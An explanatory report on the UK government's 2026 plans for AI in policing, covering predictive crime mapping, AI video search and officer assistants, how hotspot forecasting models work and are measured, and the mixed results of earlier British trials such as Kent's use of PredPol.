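# Predictive policing, AI video search and AI assistants in the UK's 2026 police reform plans

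## What did the government announce in January 2026?

On 26 January 2026 the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, published a white paper on police reform and set aside £115 million over three years for artificial intelligence (AI) in policing. A white paper sets out what ministers intend to do. It is not law, and Parliament must approve the parts that need new powers. At the start of 2026, police leaders in England and Wales promoted three uses of AI apart from facial recognition: predictive policing, which uses data and statistical software to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it; software that searches video footage for a suspect; and assistants that help officers with law, guidance and paperwork.

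Much of the publicity came from a newspaper interview with a senior police figure a week earlier, which went further than the white paper. The interview's most striking idea, software that picks out the 1,000 men most dangerous to women and girls, does not appear in the white paper.

### Who decides what the police use

England and Wales have 43 police forces of very different sizes. In March 2025 Warwickshire Police had 1,141 officers and Greater Manchester Police had 8,156, according to the Home Office's white paper, *From local to national* (2026). London's Metropolitan Police is larger than either. A chief constable (in London, a commissioner) has direction and control of each force. The Home Secretary answers to Parliament for policing but does not tell chiefs whether to mount an operation or how to investigate a crime, a principle known as operational independence. Each force also chooses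 and buys its own technology. A minister who announces an AI tool for "the police" is therefore usually offering money, testing and advice, which each chief can accept or decline.

The College of Policing is the professional body for the police. Since 2012 it has set many of the standards and much of the training for the service. It also collects evidence on which methods work, but it commands no officers and has little power to make a force follow its advice. Its chief executive, Sir Andy Marsh, gave the interview. He was previously chief constable of Avon and Somerset Police, which built at least 23 predictive models, as Wilding and Burgess found in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*.

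The Home Office plans to change this arrangement by merging forces into larger ones and creating a National Police Service, which would absorb the College and have the power to set mandatory standards for technology and data. Until the service exists, the current division of powers remains in place.

### Terms

"Predictive policing" refers to two activities that need different data and carry different risks. Place-based prediction estimates where and when crime is more likely, and usually produces a map of hotspots, which are small areas where recorded crime is concentrated. Person-based prediction scores or ranks named people by the harm or offending expected of them. The civil liberties group Liberty puts both under one heading in *Demand Limits on Police AI*, and adds a variant that estimates who the victims might be. The risks differ because an error in a hotspot map sends a patrol to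 a quiet street, while an error about a person can bring police to their home.

A false positive is a person or place that a tool wrongly flags. Precision is the share of a tool's flags that are right. If a tool flags 100 people as likely burglars and eight of them go on to commit a burglary, the other 92 are false positives and the precision is 8 per cent. Wilding and Burgess obtained records showing that one Avon and Somerset burglary model had a precision below 10 per cent for more than three years, though the force told them that it never put the model into use. Precision does not count the burglars a tool fails to flag, so a tool with high precision may still miss most offenders.

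All these tools learn from recorded crime, but the Home Office cites an estimate that less than half of crime reaches the police. The share that is recorded also changes over time. Police recorded 74 per cent more sexual offences in 2024 than in 2016, and the Home Office sees the rise in recorded violence against women and girls as a sign that victims have become more willing to come forward. Software trained on those records alone cannot distinguish a rise in reporting from a rise in attacks.

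### The interview

Marsh spoke to *The Telegraph* about a week before the white paper came out. *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing' to identify and catch criminals* (McCaffrey, 2026), published by GB News on 19 January, is the fullest account of the interview in another outlet. Marsh named "predictive analytics" as one of three major uses for AI. His example was the V1000, a proposed national version of the V100. The V100 is the Metropolitan Police's monthly list of the 100 suspects linked to the most harm to women and girls. He said such men often move from one victim to another and are hard to convict, and that he wanted to use predictive tools to "take the battle to those individuals".

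The other two uses were video search and an assistant for officers. According to the account McCaffrey relayed, the search system finds suspects in CCTV and doorbell footage 60 per cent faster than earlier methods. The assistant, on trial in Greater Manchester, gives officers at domestic violence calls immediate access to criminal law and guidance and helps them prepare interviews with suspects. Marsh expected AI to save tens or even hundreds of thousands of hours now spent on paperwork and checking.

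Reports differed on how firm the plans were. The trade press treated them as options. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* described the police as "considering" the tools, reported that two forces were testing the video search, and wrote that prediction "could" identify the 1,000 men. Two days after McCaffrey's article, The Spectator Australia's *The police won't be allowed to use AI to solve crimes* (2026) said that police technology "will" do this. Marsh's quoted words are closer to the cautious version. He described what "we want to do", and the standards body he heads has no investigators of its own.

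Reports also differ on what the figure of about 100 AI projects counts. McCaffrey reported that forces were testing around 100 projects, while Wilding and Burgess wrote that the College was examining around 100 tools already in use. In a longer quotation in Biometric Update, Marsh said that the College had gathered 1,400 "innovative practices" from policing, around 100 of them related to AI. He said the College's job was to test them rigorously and then spread the ones that work "like wildfire through policing". The figure is therefore a rough count of candidates for evaluation, some of which forces were already using. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) cites a map by the research project Probable Futures that located over 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales by the middle of the year. The two counts need not conflict, since a practice under evaluation is not necessarily a tool in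 use.

### The Panopticon remark

News reports set Marsh's plans beside a remark that Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, made in a conversation with Tony Blair, the former prime minister. According to Eaton (2025), in *Why Tony Blair is watching Shabana Mahmood*, they spoke on stage on 10 December 2025 at the Christmas party of Blair's policy institute. Mahmood said that her "ultimate vision" had been to achieve with AI what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had attempted with his Panopticon, so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". The Panopticon was an eighteenth-century design for a circular prison in which guards could observe every inmate at all times.

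Mahmood was talking about her earlier job as Justice Secretary, the minister in charge of prisons. The sentence began "When I was in justice" and concerned "that part of the criminal justice system". She held that post from July 2024 to September 2025, according to Irish Legal News' *UK home secretary dreams of AI-powered 'panopticon'*, and while in it she used almost the same phrase in an interview that Gove (2025) published as *Shabana Mahmood*. Prisons were about to run out of room, and she wanted more offenders to serve their sentences in the community, where she thought technology could check on their behaviour. In that context, the "you" whom the state watches is a convicted offender.

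That context does not settle the matter, because she then applied the idea to policing. *Shabana Mahmood and the Last Argument of Power* (2026), a hostile political blog post, quotes her at greater length, continuing "Similarly, in the world of policing". She went on to discuss live facial recognition and using AI "to get ahead of the criminals". Police deal with suspects, witnesses and passers-by as well as convicts, so the comparison was bound to alarm people. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of Liberty, told the House of Lords that she had thought the quotation was fake news. Lord Katz replied for the government that it had no plan for "mass surveillance of the population" and that the law requires police to process personal data only where necessary and proportionate. The white paper does not mention the Panopticon.

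### What the white paper commits to

A search of the white paper for "predict" finds one instance, in a passage about staffing. The Home Office argues there that forces have cut civilian specialists to maintain officer numbers, and that officers should work with crime analysts "to use data that predicts hotspots". This is place-based prediction, offered as a reason to employ analysts, and the Home Office attaches no product, budget or deadline to it. The white paper does not include V1000 or any plan to score or rank named people.

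In the white paper, the Home Office also promises an "integrated crime mapping system" for England and Wales, which would chart crime trends, starting with knife crime, and might later include health and education data. It does not describe this system as predictive or as AI, although in August 2025 the government announced what appears to be the same project in *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, as an interactive map showing where crime "is most likely to happen", fully working by 2030. Elsewhere in the white paper, the Home Office writes that technology can link data sources and spot "patterns of offending and dangerous behaviour", and that it will ensure all areas benefit. A force could cite that sentence to justify a person-based tool, but it does not oblige anyone to build one. There have also been 53 panels since November 2025 that identify children at risk of being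 drawn into crime and refer them to support services, but the Home Office does not mention any software in connection with them.

The firm commitments on AI are mostly about administration. The largest is a new National Centre for AI in Policing, PoliceAI, with a laboratory to build and test tools, a team to help forces adopt them, and an oversight function that will keep a public register of the AI in use. For its first year the Home Office listed these tasks:

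- disclosure, the duty to hand relevant evidence to the defence
- analysis of CCTV footage
- production of case files
- recording and classifying crimes
- translating and transcribing documents

Of the three uses that Marsh described, only video analysis is plainly on this list. Elsewhere, the document describes tools similar to his assistants. Pilots in force control rooms use AI to help call handlers with administrative tasks and to point out risks during a call. A handful of forces use chatbots to sort non-urgent online queries, and the Home Office will support their spread across the country "if they prove successful". It also promises to keep paying for software that semi-automatically redacts video, hiding sensitive details before the footage goes into a case file. It will also keep funding robotic process automation for repetitive data entry, which was already helping more than 25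 forces.

The Home Office expects the first-year work to free 6 million hours a year, the equivalent of 3,000 full-time staff. According to a footnote, officials multiplied the planned spending by the average hours saved per pound in existing pilots, mainly of tools for redacting and triaging files. The method assumes that money spent on translation or crime recording will save as much time as money spent on redaction, and that a national rollout will save time at the same rate as the pilots. The Home Office calls the result "a rough approximation of magnitude". Policing Minister Sarah Jones repeated the 3,000 figure in June without that caveat.

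The estimate for redaction has a more detailed basis. The Home Office compared current practice in several forces with the same work done using better tools, and concluded that officers could save up to 60 per cent of the time, or 11,000 officer days a month. (Marsh's estimate for video search, a different task, is also 60 per cent by coincidence.) At seven and a half hours a day, that is 990,000 hours a year, which is evidently the source of the "1 million hours" that the government later advertised. The saving depends on all 43 forces using the tools as part of an efficient process.

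### PoliceAI and the money

PoliceAI opened on 10 June 2026, with the College of Policing as its host and Alex Murray as interim director. The UK Government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* gave its budget as £75 million over three years. In the white paper, the larger sum of £115 million announced in January was for developing, testing and rolling out AI across all forces, with the centre leading the work. The police service's own website loosely attached the whole sum to the centre in its headline, *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026).

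The £75 million is part of £140 million for AI over three years, which also covers 40 more live facial recognition units. A minister told the House of Lords on 1 July that the total was £141 million and that the units would cost over £11 million, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism* (2026). Subtracting the cost of the centre and the units from £140 million leaves about £54 million, which the launch announcement does not itemise.

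It is unclear how the £115 million announced in January became £140 million in June. Adding facial recognition funding does not explain the increase. The Home Office's white paper listed over £26 million for a national facial recognition system and £11.6 million for live facial recognition, separate from the work of PoliceAI, which would bring the total to about £153 million. Either the January figures overlapped or the budget changed in the following months. In June the government also announced £16.5 million for contact between police and the public, including AI that transcribes emergency and non-emergency calls, but did not make clear whether the £140 million includes this money.

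The centre's first priority is evidence handling. Up to ten forces are to run large pilots in 2026–27 of tools that help officers sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence, and the government plans to extend the tools to every force in 2027. It set that date before the pilots had produced results, which is in tension with Marsh's promise to evaluate tools before spreading them. The centre will also lead the police response to crimes committed with AI, such as fake intimate images, and help forces return stolen tools to their owners. The police service's account, Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026), adds CCTV analysis and the transcription of 999 and 101 calls to the first-year list. Neither list includes prediction, and the closest item is software that links crime reports to find patterns in demand.

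Person-based prediction was still being researched that summer. In July, the College of Policing's website listed a project called *Testing the use of advanced data analytics on large-scale police data*, which aims to identify high-risk perpetrators of violence against women and girls. The project has a twelve-month plan, with the last four months set aside for comparing the new models with the existing way of choosing suspects and checking how well the models perform for different groups of people. Mahmood was still Home Secretary in July, but Biometric Update reported in *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* that Keir Starmer was by then a caretaker prime minister. Most of the three-year programme would therefore fall to his successor.

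| Tool | Who announced it | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| National crime map (place-based) | Government, August 2025; Home Office white paper, January 2026 | In development; prototypes due by April 2026, full operation by 2030 |
| V1000 (person-based) | Marsh, January 2026; absent from the white paper | Proposal; related research project on the College's website, July 2026 |
| AI video search | Marsh; CCTV analysis also in the white paper | Two forces testing, January 2026; CCTV analysis a PoliceAI priority, June 2026 |
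| Assistants for officers | Marsh | Trial in Greater Manchester, January 2026 |
| Sorting and summarising digital evidence | PoliceAI launch; disclosure also in the white paper | Pilots in up to ten forces planned for 2026–27, all forces in 2027 |
| Control-room assistance | White paper | Pilots, January 2026; new money for call transcription, June 2026 |
| Public chatbots | White paper | In use in a handful of forces, January 2026 |
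| Video redaction | White paper | National rollout under way, June 2026 |

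## How does software predict where crime will happen?

The national crime map, the main place-based tool in the government's plans, uses an old technique. Software counts the crimes police recorded in each small area, ranks the areas and marks those with the most crimes for attention. More elaborate methods weight past crimes differently, usually by counting recent and nearby ones more heavily. All these methods rely on the observation that crime tends to recur where it has already happened.

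### From crime reports to a patrol map

The software uses a list of recorded crimes, each with an offence type, a place and a time, any of which can be inexact. A householder who returns from a fortnight away to find they have been burgled cannot say which night it happened, so an analyst has to pick a date or spread the burglary across the fortnight. The data that police publish are even less precise. Safer Streets' *Crime Concentration Explorer* (2025), a demonstration map by a University of Leeds team, relies on public records that give only the month of each crime, a slightly shifted location and one of about a dozen categories. There is no category for knife crime or violence against women and girls, so the team used "possession of weapons" and "violence and sexual offences", which also include many other offences.

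The UK government wants the software to use richer data. Its August 2025 announcement of the national map listed criminal records, the locations of previous incidents and "behavioural patterns of known offenders", shared between police, councils and social services. The last item makes place-based prediction harder to separate from person-based prediction. If the software uses data on where known offenders live or spend time, it can direct patrols to their streets without scoring any of them individually.

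Next, an analyst divides the map into cells. Census areas have roughly similar populations but very different sizes, since a rural one may cover many square kilometres. The cells in a grid of squares or hexagons are all the same size, but can contain anything from a tower block to an empty moor. Street segments vary in both size and population, and their large number makes the calculations slower. Safer Streets' *Measuring Crime Concentration (Part 1)* (2025) warns that the choice of cell greatly affects how concentrated crime appears to be.

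The Home Office's map divides England and Wales into 1.46 million hexagons of about 0.1 square kilometres each, according to the UK government's knife crime plan of April 2026. A hexagon of that size is nearly 400 metres across at its widest and can contain a dozen streets in a city, although the government says the map allows local agencies to pinpoint specific streets.

The software then scores each cell using one of the methods below, and the police turn the scores into instructions for officers. An officer might start a shift with a map of a few highlighted cells, the hours when past offences clustered there, and a request to walk through each one. The government favours short, frequent patrols. A flagged area may also receive better CCTV, facial recognition, youth workers and knife arches (walk-through metal detectors).

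In the government's example, from Brixton in south London, the map only highlighted two cells with many knife offences. Police and the local council then investigated and found that phone robberies were the main cause. They also found the junctions where the robberies happened and the places where people hid knives, and identified individuals behind much of the problem.

### Counting past crimes

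The simplest score is the number of crimes recorded in a cell over some past period. Even this involves three decisions: the size and shape of the cells, how many months of records to count (the lookback window), and how often to redraw the hotspots. Davies, Birks and Smith set these out for the Leeds project in *What are we measuring?* and tested how different choices affected the result, using three years of public data on violence and sexual offences in West Yorkshire.

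They found that small cells and short lookback windows produced hotspots with more of the crime in fewer places, so patrolling them could in principle prevent more. But those hotspots also moved around more from one period to the next. Larger cells and longer windows gave steadier but less concentrated hotspots. The right choice depends on what the police intend to do, because patrols can move every month but new street lighting can't.

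Small cells also make crime look concentrated when it is not. In its knife crime plan, the government reports that all the knife crime recorded in 2024–25 fell in under 2.5 per cent of the hexagons, and calls the pattern "stark". But police record roughly 50,000 knife offences a year in England and Wales, and there are 1.46 million hexagons. Even if the offences were spread at random, they would fall in only about 3.4 per cent of the hexagons, so the 2.5 per cent figure is weak evidence of concentration. The plan's map of central Birmingham is much better evidence. It shows three hexagons with 18 or 19 knife offences each, while the national average is about one offence for every 29 hexagons.

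The Leeds team met a similar problem when it measured how concentrated antisocial behaviour was in West Yorkshire. It used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when every area has the same number of incidents and approaches one when a single area has all of them. Concentration seemed to rise every winter and fall every summer, but Safer Streets concluded that this seasonal pattern was an illusion. With fewer incidents to spread over the same areas, a quiet month can look more concentrated than a busy one even if the underlying risks have not changed.

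Davies and colleagues used back-casting to estimate how much crime police could prevent by acting on such a map. They chose hotspots using only the earlier years of their data, counted the crime in those cells in the final year, and applied a reduction taken from previous research. They assumed a fall of 15 per cent for targeted patrols and 35 per cent for problem-oriented policing, in which police and other agencies try to find and remove the cause of a recurring problem.

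Davies and colleagues estimated that targeting 420 hexagons across the country would cut antisocial behaviour and knife crime nationally by about 2.5 per cent each, retail crime by 6 per cent and street crime by 14 per cent. Each additional hexagon prevented less crime, because the worst ones were chosen first. Choosing hexagons purely by their crime counts was among the strategies that prevented the most crime nationally, but they noted that it substantially affected workload and how fairly the response was shared out. The estimates are only as reliable as the assumed reductions, which came from earlier studies of other places.

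### Near-repeat prediction

Near-repeat prediction gives a burglary from last night more weight than one from eleven months ago, whereas a plain count treats them the same. It does this because the risk to neighbouring homes rises for a few weeks after a burglary and then fades. One explanation is that the same burglar comes back, having learned the layout of the houses and the ways in and out. Another, which may also be true on the same street, is that several burglars noticed something that had always made the houses attractive, such as an alley behind them.

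To make a forecast, the software takes each recent burglary and adds points to the cells around it, with fewer points for cells farther away and for burglaries longer ago. In one simple version, a burglary adds

1 / [(1 + weeks since the burglary) × (1 + distance in cells)]

to a cell's score. A burglary in the same cell one week ago adds 1/(2 × 1), or 0.5. One that happened three weeks ago and two cells away adds 1/(4 × 3), or about 0.08. The software adds up these contributions for every cell, and the police patrol the cells with the highest totals.

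The forecast changes daily, which suits patrols but not slower work such as fitting locks. It also needs fast and accurate recording. If a force takes ten days to enter a burglary in its system, much of the period of raised risk will have passed before the map changes. The method suits some crimes better than others, and it gives no useful forecast for a cell with no recent offences, even if the cell had many last year.

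### The self-exciting point process

A self-exciting point process is a mathematical model of events at particular places and times, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. PredPol, the American product that Kent Police tried, applied the idea to crime, combining the long-term risk of a place with the short-term effect of recent crimes.

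In words, the expected rate of crime equals a background rate plus the sum of decaying contributions from recent crimes. In symbols:

λ(x, t) = μ(x) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, t − tᵢ)

Here λ is the expected rate at place x and time t, and μ is the background rate at that place. The sum runs over every earlier crime i, at place xᵢ and time tᵢ. The function g gives the extra risk from that crime, and it shrinks with distance and time.

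For example, suppose cell A has a background rate of 0.5 burglaries a week and no recent burglaries. Cell B has a background rate of 0.1, but has just had one burglary and had another a week ago. In this example, each burglary initially adds 0.4 a week to the expected rate, the extra risk halves every week, and none of it spills into other cells.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate | 0.5 | 0.1 |
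| Added by the burglary just now | 0 | 0.4 |
| Added by the burglary a week ago | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expected rate now (burglaries a week) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Expected rate after three more weeks with no burglary | 0.5 | 0.175 |

The patrol should go to B today. If nothing more has happened three weeks later, B's extra risk will have shrunk from 0.6 to 0.075 and the patrol should go to A. A count of the past year's burglaries would probably send the patrol to A both times, while a method based only on near-repeats would send it to B both times, since A has no recent burglaries to score.

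Even a good forecast can be very uncertain. If the rate in B, the highest-ranked cell, stayed at 0.7 for a week, the chance of at least one burglary there would be 1 − e⁻⁰·⁷, or about 50 per cent. Real cells are often much smaller and forecasts often cover a single shift, so most patrol visits will not coincide with a crime, even when the model is right.

The software has to estimate both the background rates and the decay from past records, which do not show which burglaries were background and which followed from others. A common procedure starts with a guess at μ and g, then calculates, for each past burglary, the probability that an earlier one triggered it. It uses those probabilities to improve the estimates and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing significantly. The result describes a pattern but does not establish its cause. If failed street lights led to a cluster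 of burglaries in one week, the model would treat the earlier burglaries as triggers for the later ones.

In the example, each burglary leads to about 0.58 further burglaries on average as its effect fades. The fitted numbers make sense only if this average is below one. Otherwise, the model would predict that every burglary starts a chain that tends to grow without limit.

### Measuring accuracy

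The usual way to compare such forecasts is the prediction accuracy index, which divides the share of crimes captured by the share of the area flagged:

prediction accuracy index = (share of crimes captured) / (share of area flagged)

If 25 per cent of the following month's crimes occur in flagged cells that make up 5 per cent of the area, the index is 25/5, or 5. Flagging cells at random would give about 1. The highest possible score with 5 per cent of the area flagged is 20, when every crime occurs in the flagged cells. The crimes counted must occur after the forecast is made, because a high score on the records used to draw the map only shows that it fits past crimes.

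The index can be very high when the flagged area is small, so a score is hard to interpret without the shares of crime and area behind it. In the Leeds estimates, a 35 per cent reduction in knife crime in 420 hexagons would lower the national total by 2.5 per cent, so those hexagons must contain about 7 per cent of knife crime. They make up 0.029 per cent of all the hexagons, which gives an index close to 250, even though about 93 per cent of knife crime happens elsewhere. Much of the score comes from counting fields and hills in the total area, where nobody would have sent a knife crime patrol. A fairer test would leave them out or compare the map with one drawn by an experienced local officer.

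A bigger problem arises once police act on the forecast. Patrols that deter crime in the flagged cells lower the index, so a successful tool can look inaccurate. Patrols can also raise the index by recording offences that nobody would otherwise have reported, which can start the kind of feedback loop that *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated for predictive policing. The index is therefore most useful before a tool goes into service, for checking whether a complicated model forecasts better than a simple count of last year's crimes. Finding out whether patrols then reduce crime requires a trial.

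### The national crime map

The government has used several names for its mapping plans. The interactive map announced in August 2025, meant to "detect, track and predict" crime, had £4 million in initial funding and an April 2026 deadline for prototypes. The white paper's integrated crime mapping system belongs to a new Crime Prevention Unit in the Home Office, which will share it with local areas. The April 2026 knife crime plan described the hexagon map as already in use.

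These are best understood as two parts of one programme. The Home Office has a working map of past knife crime, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, is paying for work to extend it to cover more crimes, use more data and predict future crime. The 2025 announcement said the prototypes would "enhance the mapping system" and that the work built on the Home Office's existing maps of knife crime hotspots. In the knife crime plan, the government also provisionally allocated £15 million over three years to improve "our crime mapping", including with AI, and said UKRI would deliver this through the same research programme that runs the 2025 challenge.

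One of the Leeds researchers' stated aims is to contribute to a "national integrated mapping capability", and one of the strategies they simulated is the Home Office's current way of allocating hexagons. They also appear to use the same size of hexagon as the Home Office. They work with about 1.5 million "200m" hexagons. If 200m is the side length, each covers 0.104 square kilometres, which matches the Home Office's figure.

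The published results of the Home Office map are counts of knife crime offences in each hexagon over a single year. The government gives these counts as evidence that the map identifies where knife crime "is most likely to happen". They may well be a good guide to the next year, but counting is the simplest of the three methods and needs no AI.

#### Who is building it

UKRI commissioned four initial projects to map hotspots, analyse offender networks and study how online behaviour affects street violence, according to its *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* The Leeds team works on hotspots. The University of Bristol leads another project through REPHRAIN, a research centre on privacy and online harm, to design data systems that link online harms to street crime.

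Researchers led by Adam Joinson are contributing a data platform to the Bristol project. IDSB's *Data-driven insights for Safer Streets* (2025) says the platform covers every neighbourhood in England and lets analysts explore how buildings, weather, social conditions and local online discussion relate to changes in antisocial behaviour, violence and sexual offences. The paper does not mention Wales, which the national map must include.

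Joining such work to the Home Office map will take some care, because the platform uses census areas, as health and education statistics often do, while the map uses hexagons. Analysts would have to estimate how many of a census area's residents live in each hexagon that overlaps it. The Leeds team has pointed out that placing residents at random across a census area gives unrealistic estimates where the area includes farmland, large industrial sites or a lake. An error in the estimate would make a hexagon look more or less dangerous per resident than it is.

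#### Whether the prototypes arrived

Parts of a prototype exist. The Leeds demonstration map was online by August 2025, at first for West Yorkshire only, and the team later replaced it with a version that covers more areas and has more features. The researchers also reported sorting three years of crime records for all of England and Wales, about 18 million incidents, into hexagons in under ten seconds. These tools show that a national map is technically feasible, but they display and analyse past crime, while ministers described a real-time predictive map.

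A prototype of that map was due in spring 2026, but there is little sign that it arrived on time. That spring, UKRI's *£50m research and innovation programme launched to make Britain’s streets safer* said that the second phase of the challenge "will develop" an AI-powered national crime map, covering knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and antisocial behaviour at street level. UKRI's *Safer Streets mission*, a progress page updated on 27 July 2026, lists a dashboard about safety in parks, a training tool on child sexual exploitation and a study of chatbots among the programme's outputs, but no national map. It still gives 2030 as the date for the map. It also reports that £3.5 million went to 27 projects in 2025–26, across the crime mapping challenge and a separate one on violence against women and girls. That is less than the £4 million announced for mapping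 alone, although some of the £4 million may be spent in later years.

The police are already using the simpler map to decide where money goes. A fund of £26.25 million for 2026–27 covers 27 police force areas that together have 90 per cent of knife crime. Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* reported that to receive a share, a force must agree small target areas with the Home Office and draw up a plan to cut knife crime in each by at least 33 per cent in two years. UKRI's pilots have a similar target of 30 per cent.

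Those targets are close to the reduction the Leeds team assumed in its national estimate, so meeting them in a few hundred hexagons should lower knife crime across the country by a few per cent. The government aims to halve knife crime within a decade, so most of the fall would have to come from its other measures or from covering far more hexagons, each with less crime to prevent.

### Predictors of police demand

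The national map may draw on health and education data, so there should be some reason to think that those data help to predict crime. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand*, a rapid evidence review published on 16 July 2026, gathered research on factors associated with crime and with other demands on police time, such as road accidents. Its researchers found 928 papers through Google Scholar and kept 62, all about the UK. Of these, 26 met all the criteria, including a large sample, a date between 2011 and 2021 and the use of regression, a statistical method for relating one quantity to several others. The other 36 each missed one criterion.

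The 62 papers contained 1,114 analyses linking 49 predictors to 27 kinds of demand. Deprivation and income inequality were associated with more burglary, robbery and theft, and unemployment with more violent crime. Changes in the size, density and turnover of the population were generally associated with more crime. A rise in the number of prisoners held in a police force area was associated with less crime. Busier roads, longer road networks and more junctions were associated with more road accidents.

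The review graded the evidence for each predictor by the number of analyses that had examined it. Evidence was good if there were at least seven analyses, fair if there were three to six and low if there were one or two. On this scale, 18 predictors were rated good, 13 fair and 18 low. The grades do not reflect how large the effect was or whether the results agreed. The papers averaged 18 analyses each, so a single paper could in principle have supplied enough for a "good" rating. The Home Office also stressed that the review established associations, not causes.

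For a crime map, most of these predictors would belong in the background rate. Deprivation and population density change slowly, so they may help to estimate the long-run risk of an area with few recorded crimes, or to plan how many officers a district will need in two years. They can add little to a forecast of which street will be burgled this week. Unlike crime counts, deprivation can also raise a poor neighbourhood's score even when its recorded crime is no higher than elsewhere.

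## Did predicting crime locations work in earlier British trials?

In the 2010s, several British police forces tested software that predicts where crime will happen. In Kent, the software predicted crime locations better than a police analyst did, but no British trial showed convincingly that using such software reduced crime.

A forecast prevents crime only if it picks the right places, officers go there, and their presence stops offences that would otherwise have happened. Most of the trials measured only some of these things. A dash in the table means the accounts discussed below give no result.

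| Trial | Accuracy of the forecast | Patrols in the flagged places | Effect on crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafford, Greater Manchester (results published 2012) | — | — | Estimated 338 fewer burglaries in a year |
| Kent, two districts, January–April 2013 | Better than an analyst | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kent, whole county, 2013–2018 | Good, according to the force | Average of 30 minutes per box in a 12-hour shift | Hard to show, according to the force |
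| Essex, 2013–2014 | — | — | Burglary 9.8 per cent lower than a year earlier |
| London, 2013–2015 | Varied by town and type of crime (tested outside London) | Patchy | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

### Accuracy

Kent Police was the first force in England and Wales to adopt PredPol, the software modelled on earthquake aftershocks. Before using it across the county, the force compared it with one of its own analysts. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports the test, which ran in Maidstone and Sevenoaks from 14 January to 7 April 2013. For each 12-hour shift, the software and the analyst each marked 20 boxes, measuring 150 metres by 150 metres, in each district. The force did not send patrols to the boxes, so officers could not change the result by acting on the forecasts.

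The analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task and relied mainly on intelligence about prolific offenders, such as where they lived and worked. The software used only crime reports from the previous year. Over the 58 days that counted, the two districts had 1,191 relevant crimes. The software's boxes contained 99 of them, 52 per cent more than the analyst's 65. Kent's own evaluation, quoted in openDemocracy's *Predictive policing*, found a 59 per cent advantage for the software. The evidence from either district alone is borderline, but the combined result is unlikely to be due to chance.

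The practical gain was modest. The software's boxes contained 34 more crimes than the analyst's, or about four more a week across both districts. The software marked roughly 4,600 boxes, counting each shift separately, and about 98 per cent of them had no recorded crime during the shift.

The Metropolitan Police began a larger trial in 2013. By late 2014, three commercial products each covered two London boroughs, and a model built by the force's own analysts was supposed to cover the other 26. The in-house model used a simple near-repeat method that gave crimes from the past week three times the weight of those from two to three weeks ago and excluded anything older.

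For *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (2015), Bryant, Azhar and colleagues tested all four products on crime in Reading and Slough, because patrols in London were already using the forecasts. From January to April 2015, each supplier forecast four types of crime for every eight-hour shift, and could mark boxes covering about 0.31 square kilometres of each town. Between 9 and 18 per cent of the crimes in Reading fell inside the boxes, depending on the product, and between 4 and 10 per cent in Slough. No product was clearly better than the others in both towns. The evaluators kept the products anonymous, so their results do not show how the in-house model ranked.

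The overall figures for Reading combine results that varied widely by type of crime. The products captured 13 to 54 per cent of thefts from the person, such as pickpocketing, but at most 5 per cent of burglaries. When the evaluators mapped one product's successful theft forecasts, many were in and around the main shopping centre, an area local officers could probably have identified without software. The numbers were also small, with only 23 robberies in Reading during the test, and Bryant and colleagues had "considerable doubts" about the reliability of the results.

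Errors in police records make forecasts for such small boxes hard to judge. Bryant and colleagues cite research by West Midlands Police and the University of Salford, which found that only 31 per cent of robberies had the correct location on record. The average error was 193 metres, more than the width of a PredPol box. An error of that size can make a correct forecast look wrong, and it also puts the next forecast in the wrong place.

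### Patrols

After adopting the software, Kent Police recorded how long officers spent in the boxes. For August 2014 to January 2015, Bryant and colleagues calculated an average of 30 minutes out of a possible 12 hours, with a standard deviation of 42 minutes, so some boxes got far more attention than others.

In *Data and evidence challenges facing place-based policing*, Hutt, Bowers and colleagues (2018) used location signals from officers' radios to reconstruct foot patrols in the London borough of Southwark in October and November 2014. Software from an outside supplier flagged about 32 boxes per shift, each 250 metres by 250 metres. Officers on foot did not enter 65 per cent of these boxes during the relevant shift. Many of the shorter visits were probably by officers passing through on other business. The exact times are uncertain because the radios usually sent a position only every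 five minutes, and the researchers had to assume officers walked in a straight line between signals.

Officers' opinions help to explain this. In a Metropolitan Police survey in spring 2015, 23 per cent of respondents used the maps every shift, while 52 per cent used them sporadically or not at all. More than half thought the forecasts were inaccurate or no better than earlier methods. Only about 100 people responded, and they chose to take part, so the percentages are rough. In earlier surveys by postgraduate students, sceptical officers most often complained that the boxes covered places they already knew about or places where they found little crime.

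Most visits are uneventful even when a forecast is good, so that second complaint does not prove that the forecasts were wrong. Bryant and colleagues thought vendors' publicity had raised expectations too high, and recommended teaching officers that the maps show probabilities.

### Effect on crime

Kent Police based its first claims of success on before-and-after comparisons. Street violence fell by 6 per cent during a four-month pilot of PredPol in the north of the county, starting in December 2012. The force also reported a 4 per cent fall in all crime towards the end of the pilot. It extended PredPol to the whole county in April 2013, and recorded crime rose over the following year. According to the BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*, the police attributed the rise to officers not knowing how to use the software.

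A better explanation is that Kent changed how it recorded crime. HMIC, the police inspectorate, found in *Kent PEEL 2014* (2014) that the force's unusually large increase in recorded crime over four years came mainly from bringing its recording into line with national standards. Both the rise and the small falls during the pilot are therefore poor evidence of whether PredPol worked.

Essex Police made a similar claim for Operation Insight, which it launched in October 2013. House burglaries fell to 6,104, from 6,766 in the same months a year earlier, according to Police Professional's *Predictive policing cuts burglary rates*. The chief constable credited predictive policing, but also prompt arrests, better crime-scene work and closer management of known offenders. A year-on-year comparison cannot separate the effects of these measures from each other or from a general fall in burglary.

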